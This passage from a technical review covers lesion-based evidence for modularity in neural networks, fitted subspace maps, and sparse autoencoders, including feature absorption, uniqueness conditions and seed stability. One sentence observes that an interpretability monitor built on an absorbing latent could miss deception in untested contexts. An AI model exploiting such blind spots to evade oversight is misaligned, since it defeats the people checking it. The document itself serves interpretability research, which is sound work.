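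Sternberg (1999) extended the reasoning from damage to any experimental change. Two parts of a process, A and B, are separately modifiable if one factor changes A but not B, and another changes B but not A. To show this directly, a researcher needs a pure measure of each part, which reflects that part alone, and has to establish that each measure stays the same when the other part changes. Finding no significant change in a noisy measure isn't enough to establish this.

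Sternberg reasons from modules to the data they would produce. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011) points out that experimenters usually want to infer the modules from the data, which is harder.

### Plaut's counterexample

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, showed that the inference from separate damage to separate units can fail. Plaut damaged a network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. The network maps letters to semantic features through a hidden layer. A loop of "clean-up" units then pulls an imprecise meaning towards the nearest one it has learned. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, but no part of the network was reserved for either kind.

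Damage to the connections between the letters and the hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words. Bullinaria explains that concrete words use the clean-up units more because their meanings are richer. However, random damage at either site sometimes had the opposite effect. Two copies of the network with the same amount of damage in the same place could therefore show a double dissociation, with one copy worse at abstract words and the other worse at concrete words.

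Malharin and colleagues found something similar in a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained 10 networks, made 10 copies of each, and deleted between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. When they deleted connections from letters to meanings, most copies became worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some became worse at concrete words. Deleting connections among the semantic features produced a deficit only for concrete words.

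*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations in another network to the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough copies of a network, a few will do unusually badly on each task by chance. A neuropsychologist who has two patients with striking deficits can't easily tell whether they come from the tails, but someone studying an artificial network can repeat the damage hundreds of times and compare the averages.

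Bullinaria objects that many of these results come from networks that are too small. In a small network, a single connection may contribute more to an output than the net total of all the connections, so deleting it has large and erratic effects. Single neurons then behave like modules. In larger networks, the double dissociations disappeared, leaving single dissociations in which regular items survived more damage than irregular ones. Plaut's network had only 10 units in each hidden and clean-up layer. Bullinaria still accepts that Plaut's two sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and thinks the remaining dispute is about whether to call the sites modules.

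Despite these objections, a double dissociation still shows that two functions depend on different parts of the network to different degrees, if it holds on average over many lesions and is not a resource artefact. *Commentary on Thomas* interprets Plaut's result this way. Such a dissociation does not show that either part serves only one function, or where one part ends and the other begins. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general rule for uncovering structure, although a particular pattern of damage can still count against a particular model.

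### Lesions in trained networks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, applied the idea to individual weights. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that switched off weights while preserving one chosen function. The remaining weights were the candidate unit, and comparing the masks for two functions showed how many weights the functions shared. Common networks often did not reuse weights when a task required the same operation in two places, so this criterion can count one operation as two units.

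*Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper and colleagues, 2021) tested clusters of neurons found from weights or from correlated activity. It measured each cluster's importance (how much the network's performance depends on it) and coherence (how consistently its neurons respond to the same features of the input). Even clustering by weights alone found important, coherent clusters. But a cluster can be important without meeting the test of specificity.

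Groups of neurons can also have separate functions without equally separate wiring. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained networks with a penalty on the information shared between groups of neurons. The groups' activity separated earlier in training than their weights did, and the weights separated only moderately.

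Han and colleagues ran the largest lesion study of language models covered here. They found that related tasks share more of their most influential neurons than unrelated tasks do. To test whether these neurons matter, they took the top 0.1 per cent for one task and replaced their activations while the model ran a different task. The replacement values were those the neurons would have on a version of the problem with a different answer. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of the 46 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The table gives the falls by domain, in percentage points.

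| Domain | Its own neurons, tested on its other tasks | Its own neurons, tested on other domains | Other domains' neurons, tested on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

These results are double dissociations. They are averages over many tasks and six models, so Plaut's worry about unusual cases applies little here. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the differences were not statistically significant.

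The replacement values make the effects look larger than ordinary damage would, because they push the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing information. When Han and colleagues set the neurons to zero instead, in Qwen2.5-32B, the fall within formal reasoning was 6.2 points rather than 32.9, and the fall within language was 8.5 rather than 19.6. The domains still dissociated, but these neurons are better described as able to change the answer than as necessary for it.

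The groups also lack a clear boundary. In the same model, damaging the top 0.05 per cent of neurons reduced performance 12.9 times as much within domains as across them. With the top 5 per cent, the ratio was 2.6. The most influential neurons are quite specific, and specificity declines gradually as the group grows.

The comparison with GPT-2 already suggested that shared vocabulary does not explain the whole pattern. To check this more directly, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures that ranged from word counts to sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning). Agreement between these groups and the four domains was between 0.04 and 0.39, compared with 0.78 for groups based on shared neurons. Belonging to the same domain also predicted how many neurons two tasks shared after the researchers controlled for each measure.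 The effect was 0.14 standard deviations when they controlled for sentence embeddings, and between 0.38 and 0.47 with the other measures. Similar meanings may therefore explain some of the sharing, but not all of it.

### What neuron lesions can miss

Damage to neurons can reveal separate functions only if the functions use different neurons. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two quantities, a and b, as

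h₁ = (a + b)/√2

h₂ = (a − b)/√2

Later layers can recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. If we set h₂ to zero, both formulas give (a + b)/2, so each quantity is halved and mixed with half of the other. Setting h₁ to zero does just as much damage, because the formulas then give (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. A researcher who tried both lesions would conclude that the layer has no separate parts.

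Subtracting a/√2 from each neuron removes the direction (1, 1)/√2. The neurons become b/√2 and −b/√2, and the formulas give zero for a and the correct value for b. Removing (1, −1)/√2 instead deletes b and leaves a intact. The two removals produce a perfect double dissociation between a and b, but only along rotated axes.

Rotating the axes does not always separate two quantities. Suppose instead that h₁ = a + 0.6b and h₂ = 0.8b, so that the directions for a and b are about 53 degrees apart. Later layers recover a as h₁ − 0.75h₂ and b as 1.25h₂. Setting h₁ to zero leaves b intact, but setting h₂ to zero removes b and also changes the recovered value of a to a + 0.6b. No rotation solves this, because rotated axes stay at right angles. We can separate the quantities by computing new coordinates, z₁ = h₁ − 0.75h₂ and z₂ = 1.25h₂, setting one of them to zero and converting back.

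This conversion stretches some directions more than others. Its condition number is the ratio of the greatest stretch to the least. For two directions of unit length at an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, this ratio equals cot(θ/2), which is 1 for perpendicular directions and 2 in this example. The condition number grows without limit as θ approaches zero, so capping it sets a minimum angle between two separable directions.

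### Three levels of separation

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn these cases into a hierarchy. They multiply a layer's activation h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first two blocks are meant to serve two chosen functions, A and B, and the third holds everything else. To ablate A, they set z_A to zero and multiply by Q⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates. They try three families of matrix:

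- A permutation only reorders neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles.
- An invertible matrix with a limited condition number also allows subspaces at other angles.

Each family includes the one before it. The level at which a network is modular is the most restrictive family that separates the functions.

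Saha and colleagues tested this by ablation in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly and carry their activation from one step to the next. They fitted Q so that a linear readout from z_A could produce the answers to task A, and a readout from z_B the answers to task B. They then ablated each block at every step and computed a double dissociation index:

index = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop)

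The intended drops are the accuracy losses on the task each block is supposed to serve, and the unintended drops are the losses on the other task.

In one experiment, networks received both motion and colour inputs and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. Before ablation, accuracy was 87.2 per cent on each. Ablating the motion block reduced motion accuracy to 50.8 per cent and colour accuracy to 83.6. Ablating the colour block reduced colour accuracy to 55.8 per cent and motion accuracy to 84.6. The index is the smaller intended drop (0.314) minus the larger unintended drop (0.036), which is 0.28. This is a fairly strong result, because guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy and even a perfect separation would normally score only about 0.37. These figures are for invertible maps; groups of neurons and rotated subspaces scored close to zero at every size tested.

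The same networks show why prediction isn't enough. The single direction that best predicted the motion signal accounted for 77 per cent of its variance, and the best direction for colour did about as well. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The main comparison used networks trained on 11 tasks, some with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others with tanh. Two of the tasks were pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of neurons varied much more during one of these two tasks than during the other, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. The table gives the dissociation index.

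| Division | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, the two tasks depend on partly separate subspaces. The networks are not modular at the level of neurons, where even a search for the best assignment scored only 0.08. Earlier researchers had concluded from selectivity that these networks were not modular, which is right only for neurons. Invertible maps include every orthogonal map, so the best invertible map can't score lower than the best orthogonal one. In the softplus networks, the fitted invertible maps did score slightly lower, so the fitting must have been imperfect. A low score at any level may therefore mean only that the search failed.

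### Content, style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for content and style in image models. They rendered photographs in the styles of different paintings, then fitted Q so that images of the same scene were close together in a content block and images in the same style were close together in a style block. The test set showed each of 100 scenes in 100 styles, so each image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. Style selectivity is the share of an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block that match its style, divided by the same share in the content block. Content selectivity is the share of its 99 nearest neighbours in the content block that match its content, divided by the same share in the style block. A score of 1 means no separation. The table shows the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer.

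| Map | Style selectivity | Content selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The other image models followed the same pattern, except for the five ResNets, where both scores stayed between 1.08 and 1.25 even with invertible maps.

In language models, the researchers separated sentences with the same grammatical structure from sentences with the same meaning. Their score is 0 if both blocks find matching sentences equally well and 1 if only the intended block finds them. For the closest match in Pythia-410M, the syntax score rose from 0.33 with a permutation to 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with an invertible map. The scores for meaning were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66. (The paper's main text attributes these figures to GPT-2 XL, but its full table of results confirms that they belong to Pythia.)

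These results are weaker evidence of units than those from recurrent networks. The paper's abstract describes the vision and language subspaces as dissociating under ablation, but the experiments measured only which images or sentences were close together. Nobody removed the style block and checked whether the model could still recognise objects. Swin-Base was trained to classify objects, so it may not use the style information that the map isolates. An invertible map can also improve retrieval just by stretching the directions in which styles differ, because nearest neighbours depend on distance.

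### Could the map create the separation?

A sufficiently flexible map might produce a dissociation in any network, and the same concern applies to the fitted maps used to match networks with algorithms. Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels brought selectivity back to about 1. The label-shuffling control is less demanding, because no method could find a common style in images that don't share one.

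In a better control, the researchers tried a separation that should be impossible, between the exact content of an image of a digit and the category of digit it showed. The content determines the category, so no block can hold the content without also holding the category. The method failed to separate them, as it should have, although it separated content from style in the same images.

It also failed on pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The highest index for any such pair was 0.05. This is reassuring about false positives, but if one task uses everything the other uses plus a memory for the delay, that memory could be a distinct unit that no double dissociation would reveal.

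The controls make it unlikely that the map's flexibility produced the separation in the recurrent networks, but the researchers still influenced what counts as a unit. During fitting, Saha and colleagues saved several versions of each map and kept the one that did best on an approximate measure of dissociation. The reported maps are therefore favourable cases, although the team scored them on new trials. The limit on stretching was also loose. Some condition numbers in the image experiments reached about 10,000, which in the two-neuron example would correspond to directions about a hundredth of a degree apart.

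The index also does not show that the answer is unique, because two fits could find different subspaces and score equally well. The two blocks do not account for the whole computation either. In the motion and colour networks, ablating the remaining block reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72 per cent, so that block holds something both tasks use. The method can't determine whether this is one shared unit or several, because the researcher names two functions in advance and the map always returns two blocks and a remainder.

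## How does a sparse dictionary define a feature?

Sparse dictionary learning, unlike the fitted maps in the previous section, doesn't require a researcher to name functions in advance. The researcher records a layer's activations on a large amount of text, then searches for a dictionary, a large set of directions chosen so that adding up a few of them in the right amounts rebuilds any activation. Each direction is a candidate feature.

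### Why sparsity might recover features

The argument for the method starts from superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small networks. Superposition can arise when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If language models store features this way, finding them means working out the unknown strengths of many features from fewer measurements.

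Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (2, 0) could come from the first feature at strength 2. It could also come from strengths of 3, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. If features rarely fire together, the explanation with one active feature is much more likely. This reasoning fails when too many features are active. Equal strengths of all three, for example, produce an activation of zero, from which the strengths can't be recovered.

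*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models at about the same time. Huben and colleagues hoped it would be a step towards "enumerative safety", which means guaranteeing that a model will not do dangerous things, such as deceive people, by listing all of its features.

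Bricken and colleagues had also tried to train networks without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons remained polysemantic because responding to more than one feature can lower the loss. Suppose one on-off neuron helps predict the next token, and the input always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by its own token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron with two meanings. The group therefore left the network as it was and trained a second network to decompose its activations.

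### Encoder, decoder and loss

That second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For an activation x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a long list z with one number for each latent, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by that latent's number and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

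loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages activity, and the researcher sets its weight, λ. The decoder's directions usually have a fixed length of 1 because, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every z smaller and every direction longer, without making fewer latents active.

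Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Many of the latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

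The L1 penalty makes every active latent too weak. If a single latent should have strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z for each input. In another variant, JumpReLU, each latent has its own threshold and is zero below it.

Stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might extract features the language model itself could not access. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

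### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how a layer produced them. A transcoder has the same two-part design, but it takes an MLP block's input and tries to predict the block's output. Its loss is

‖h_out − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

where z comes from the block's input, h_in. Each latent pairs a pattern in the input with a vector to add to the output. It is therefore a candidate mechanism, whereas an SAE latent is a candidate variable. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that detects a pattern at one layer can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one, so one latent can replace a chain of latents that pass the same information along.

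*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) treats SAEs and transcoders as one optimisation problem with different inputs and targets. The difficulties described below therefore affect both.

### What makes a description cheap

The loss implicitly defines a unit as any direction that helps give the shortest sparse description of the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovering the features that actually generated the activations is a separate goal. An SAE's loss also does not depend on what later layers do with the activations. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because they could use a latent's effects on the output as an independent check.

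Suppose two features have orthogonal unit directions u and v and always fire together at strength 1. With one latent for each, the L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) is 2. A single latent in the direction (u + v)/√2, with strength √2, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41, so the two features count as one unit under this criterion. That seems reasonable, since nothing in the data distinguishes features that always occur together.

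The result is less reasonable when one feature can occur without the other. For example, u could be "starts with S" and v the word "short". With separate latents, the sparsity penalty is 1 for "snake" and 2 for "short". Suppose the merged latent replaces the "short" latent, and the encoder changes so that the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short". The penalty is still 1 for "snake" but falls to 1.41 for "short", and both words are still reconstructed perfectly. The "starts with S" latent now has an exception for "short" that is unrelated to spelling.

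Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, and prove that it lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another. In their proof, δ measures absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the average penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. Suppose the general feature is present in 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one in 5 per cent. Complete absorption then reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. Their merged direction is longer than 1, which makes it cheaper than in the example above. With directions of length 1, the penalty falls to 0.27, so absorption still pays.

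Feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows, has a similar explanation. Suppose every mathematical text activates a "maths" direction m together with either an algebra direction a or a geometry direction g, all at right angles. The best single latent is the average of the two kinds of text, a broad maths latent that leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained. Two latents, (m + a)/√2 and (m + g)/√2, reconstruct every activation exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 1.41 per text. A dictionary of three could have separate latents for m, a and g, but the penalty would rise to 2 per text, so the general maths latent disappears even when there is room for it.

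*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes splitting from absorption by the sets of inputs that latents cover. After splitting, the narrow latents together cover roughly the same inputs as the old broad latent, with little overlap between them. After absorption, the general latent still exists but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover.

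A strong penalty can have the opposite effect, replacing specific latents with a general one. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) considers k related features, such as kinds of fruit, that are active together and share a common direction. Its penalty adds λ for each active latent, regardless of the latent's strength. Using only the shared direction gives a lower loss than giving each feature its own latent when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where α is the size of each feature's distinctive part. With three features and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375, so the same network yields one fruit unit when λ is above that value and three when it is below.

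### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial activations built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. But when one feature fired only in the presence of a more general one, the general feature's latent did not fire if the specific feature was present, an effect called absorption. Absorption was partial when the general feature varied in strength, and its latent still fired when both features were present, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared in a batch version of TopK, which has no L1 penalty, because representing two features with one latent leaves room for another latent to fire.

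They then studied Gemma-2-2B, using a published collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. The task was to name the first letter of a word, for which the right answers are known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and found the latent that best matched the probe. No SAE did as well as the probes.

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S-words it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. It did not fire on "short", although a probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fired about five times as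 strongly. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does when it fires.

In an ablation test, removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters by more than 6 units, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When the researchers first subtracted the probe's direction from latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction for this word, but the dictionary included that direction in a latent that appeared to be about something else.

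Splitting is easier to handle than absorption. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lower-case l. Using both instead of one raised the F1 score for detecting L by about 0.08, while adding any further latent raised it by less than 0.01. A researcher who finds both latents can combine them. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent looks right on most examples, and the exceptions may be spread across many specific latents. A monitor that uses such a latent to detect deception could miss it in a few contexts that nobody had tested.

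To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents activated. They counted a case only if one other latent pointed slightly towards the probe's direction and its ablation effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, including some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together.

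It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, without ablation. That version works at every layer but no longer shows that the absorbing latent affects the answer.

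### When is there only one answer?

Before SAEs, mathematicians had worked out when a sparse code is unique. Suppose every activation is a combination of at most k directions from a fixed dictionary. The code is unique if no two different combinations of this kind produce the same activation. This holds exactly when any 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) calls this the spark condition.

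The condition is easy to violate. Suppose a dictionary contains u, v and the merged direction (u + v)/√2. The activation 2u + v is then u at strength 2 plus v at strength 1, but it is also u at strength 1 plus the merged direction at strength √2. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so a TopK SAE's training objective favors neither. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even if training always finds the same dictionary, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well and still activate different latents.

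A stricter condition uses the dictionary's coherence, μ, which is the largest overlap between any two of its directions (0 for a right angle, 1 for the same line). A standard result guarantees that a code with k active latents is the sparsest possible, and the only one that sparse, if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M, using 4,096 latents with 40 active at a time. With 40 active latents, the guarantee requires a coherence below 0.013, but no set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.033. The guarantee therefore can't apply to any dictionary of this size with 40 active latents. At best it would cover 15.

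Codes outside the guarantee may still be unambiguous, because the guarantee covers the worst case. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, which also falls outside the guarantee. Even so, a TopK SAE recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. However, they had given the TopK SAE the correct dictionary size and k, which nobody knows for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, with 128 true features, in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4 per cent to 23.4 per cent when k was 50 instead of 20.

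When the dictionary has to be learned, the data must also contain enough different combinations of features. Nelson and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires, among other things, that for every latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other. A dictionary with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" can't meet this requirement, because any two inputs that contain the word "short" also share the letter. Pairs in which one feature implies another are common in language, and the same pairs produce absorption.

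Real activations may break the conditions in other ways. Barez and colleagues think that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because so many features are related. The theory also assumes that features are straight directions, but some may be curved. An SAE's simple encoder may also miss the best code even when only one exists. On artificial data, Nelson and colleagues cut the reconstruction error from 0.318 to 0.001 by letting the encoder refine its answer over five steps. On Pythia-160M, the same change reduced the error only from 0.179 to 0.148. Bricken and colleagues' concern about finding features that the model can't access also applies to such an encoder.

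Tang and colleagues show that a dictionary with more latents than there are true features can reach zero reconstruction error without containing any of those features. They propose fixing some latents to directions already known to be features. This helped in their tests, but it partly gives up the aim of discovering features without naming them first. Another remedy is to retrain the language model together with its SAE so that the dictionary's directions are at right angles. Barez and colleagues report that this makes the features easier to identify, although the units then belong to the retrained model, not the original.

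### Counting bits instead of latents

The sparsity penalty for an active latent is the same whether the dictionary has a thousand entries or a million, which is one reason it favours feature splitting. Description-length SAEs replace the penalty with the number of bits needed to transmit the activations. These bits encode which latents are active, how strongly they fire and the reconstruction error. A complete count also includes the bits needed to transmit the dictionary.

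Suppose each input combines two of 1,000 concepts, and all pairs are equally likely. A dictionary with one latent per concept represents each input with two active latents, while a dictionary with one latent per pair needs only one. With either dictionary, specifying which of the 499,500 possible pairs is present takes about 19 bits. A sparsity penalty favours the dictionary of pairs because it uses fewer active latents, but minimising description length favours the dictionary of concepts because it is 500 times smaller. If only a few of the pairs ever occurred, the dictionary of pairs could be the better choice. In principle, description length therefore gives a reason to stop enlarging a dictionary at a particular size.

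When two codes are equally sparse and accurate, description length can break the tie by favouring the one with more typical strengths. Such ties can matter in practice. For example, a contributor to an alignment forum found two latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary with almost the same direction. Automated labelling described one in terms of symbols and the other as expressing inability, so the explanation of an activation could depend on which latent the encoder used.

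Whether counting bits prevents absorption depends on how the latents are encoded. In the earlier example, the general feature is present in 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one in 5 per cent, both always at the same strength. If each latent is encoded separately, the most efficient code needs an average of 1.10 bits per input for separate latents and 1.01 after absorption, so counting bits still favours absorption. If the code uses the fact that "short" implies "starts with S", both dictionaries need 0.99 bits, so counting bits favours neither.

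The preferred dictionary also depends on two things a researcher still has to choose, which are how precisely the message must specify each activation and how many activations it sends using the same dictionary. Bricken and colleagues started with an information-based measure when looking for a way to judge dictionaries, but reported in 2023 that they had not yet found a satisfactory method.

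## Do dictionary features survive a change of seed, size or baseline?

Researchers have no agreed way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one, so they have turned to more basic checks. If latents are features that a network uses, they shouldn't depend much on choices that have nothing to do with the network, such as the seed that fixes an SAE's random starting weights or the size of the dictionary. An SAE should also give better results on a trained network than on one with random weights, and better results than an SAE whose own parts are random.

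### Pairing latents across seeds

Two SAEs may contain the same latents in a different order, so comparing them starts with pairing their latents. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran it once on the decoder's directions and once on the encoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but such a match would rarely arise by chance, because the cosine of two random directions in 768 dimensions is almost always within about 0.1 of zero.

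Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on an MLP block in Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

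Some of the latents without counterparts were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict when it fired with about 87 per cent accuracy. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. On average, latents that recurred in more SAEs were easier to interpret, but a researcher who trained only one SAE would still have missed some interpretable latents.

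Larger dictionaries overlapped less, as did those with more latents active at once, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which fits earlier reports of over 90 per cent overlap between small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. To explain this difference, the 2026 version of Paulo and Belrose's paper suggests that every SAE's loss has many local optima, where no small adjustment reduces the loss, and that TopK may make this worse because its output jumps when a latent enters or leaves the top k.

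Paulo and Belrose also learned that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. Agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the shared seed may explain some of it.

### Can dictionaries be made to agree?

Song and colleagues reply that researchers can achieve consistency and should aim for it. They argue that without it, researchers have to interpret every new SAE from scratch and can't replicate a circuit built from latents. They measure consistency by the average similarity of the matched pairs, which was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M.

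Song and colleagues' average of 0.80 conflicts with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent less than it appears to, because one is an average similarity and the other is a share of latents. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the average would be 0.80 even though a quarter of the latents had no real counterpart. In Song and colleagues' data, about one pair in six had a similarity below 0.58. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and a different part of the model, compared only decoder directions, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both an average and a share, which makes such comparisons easier. The average can also be much lower in other networks. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, reports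 an average of about 0.35.

Consistency depended strongly on how often a latent fired. Latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the few that fired more than 26,700 times.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU ones, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. The largest study of the question supports Paulo and Belrose. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. For each latent, they measured how often another SAE contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if this happened at least 95 per cent of the time and unstable if at most 5 per cent. The table compares several types of SAE with 16,384 latents.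 Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
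| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but the least accurate. With 91 active latents, they reconstructed the activations slightly worse than a TopK SAE with 32. The conflict with Song and colleagues may come from training details, since their standard SAE had many latents that hardly ever fired, which lowered its average. More training does not seem to remove the instability for TopK. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

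Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a dictionary is right. A method with no randomness would produce the same dictionary every time, even if its features were meaningless. Absorption is a more realistic worry because it lowers the loss, so independent SAEs may all learn the same "starts with S" latent with the same kind of hidden exceptions.

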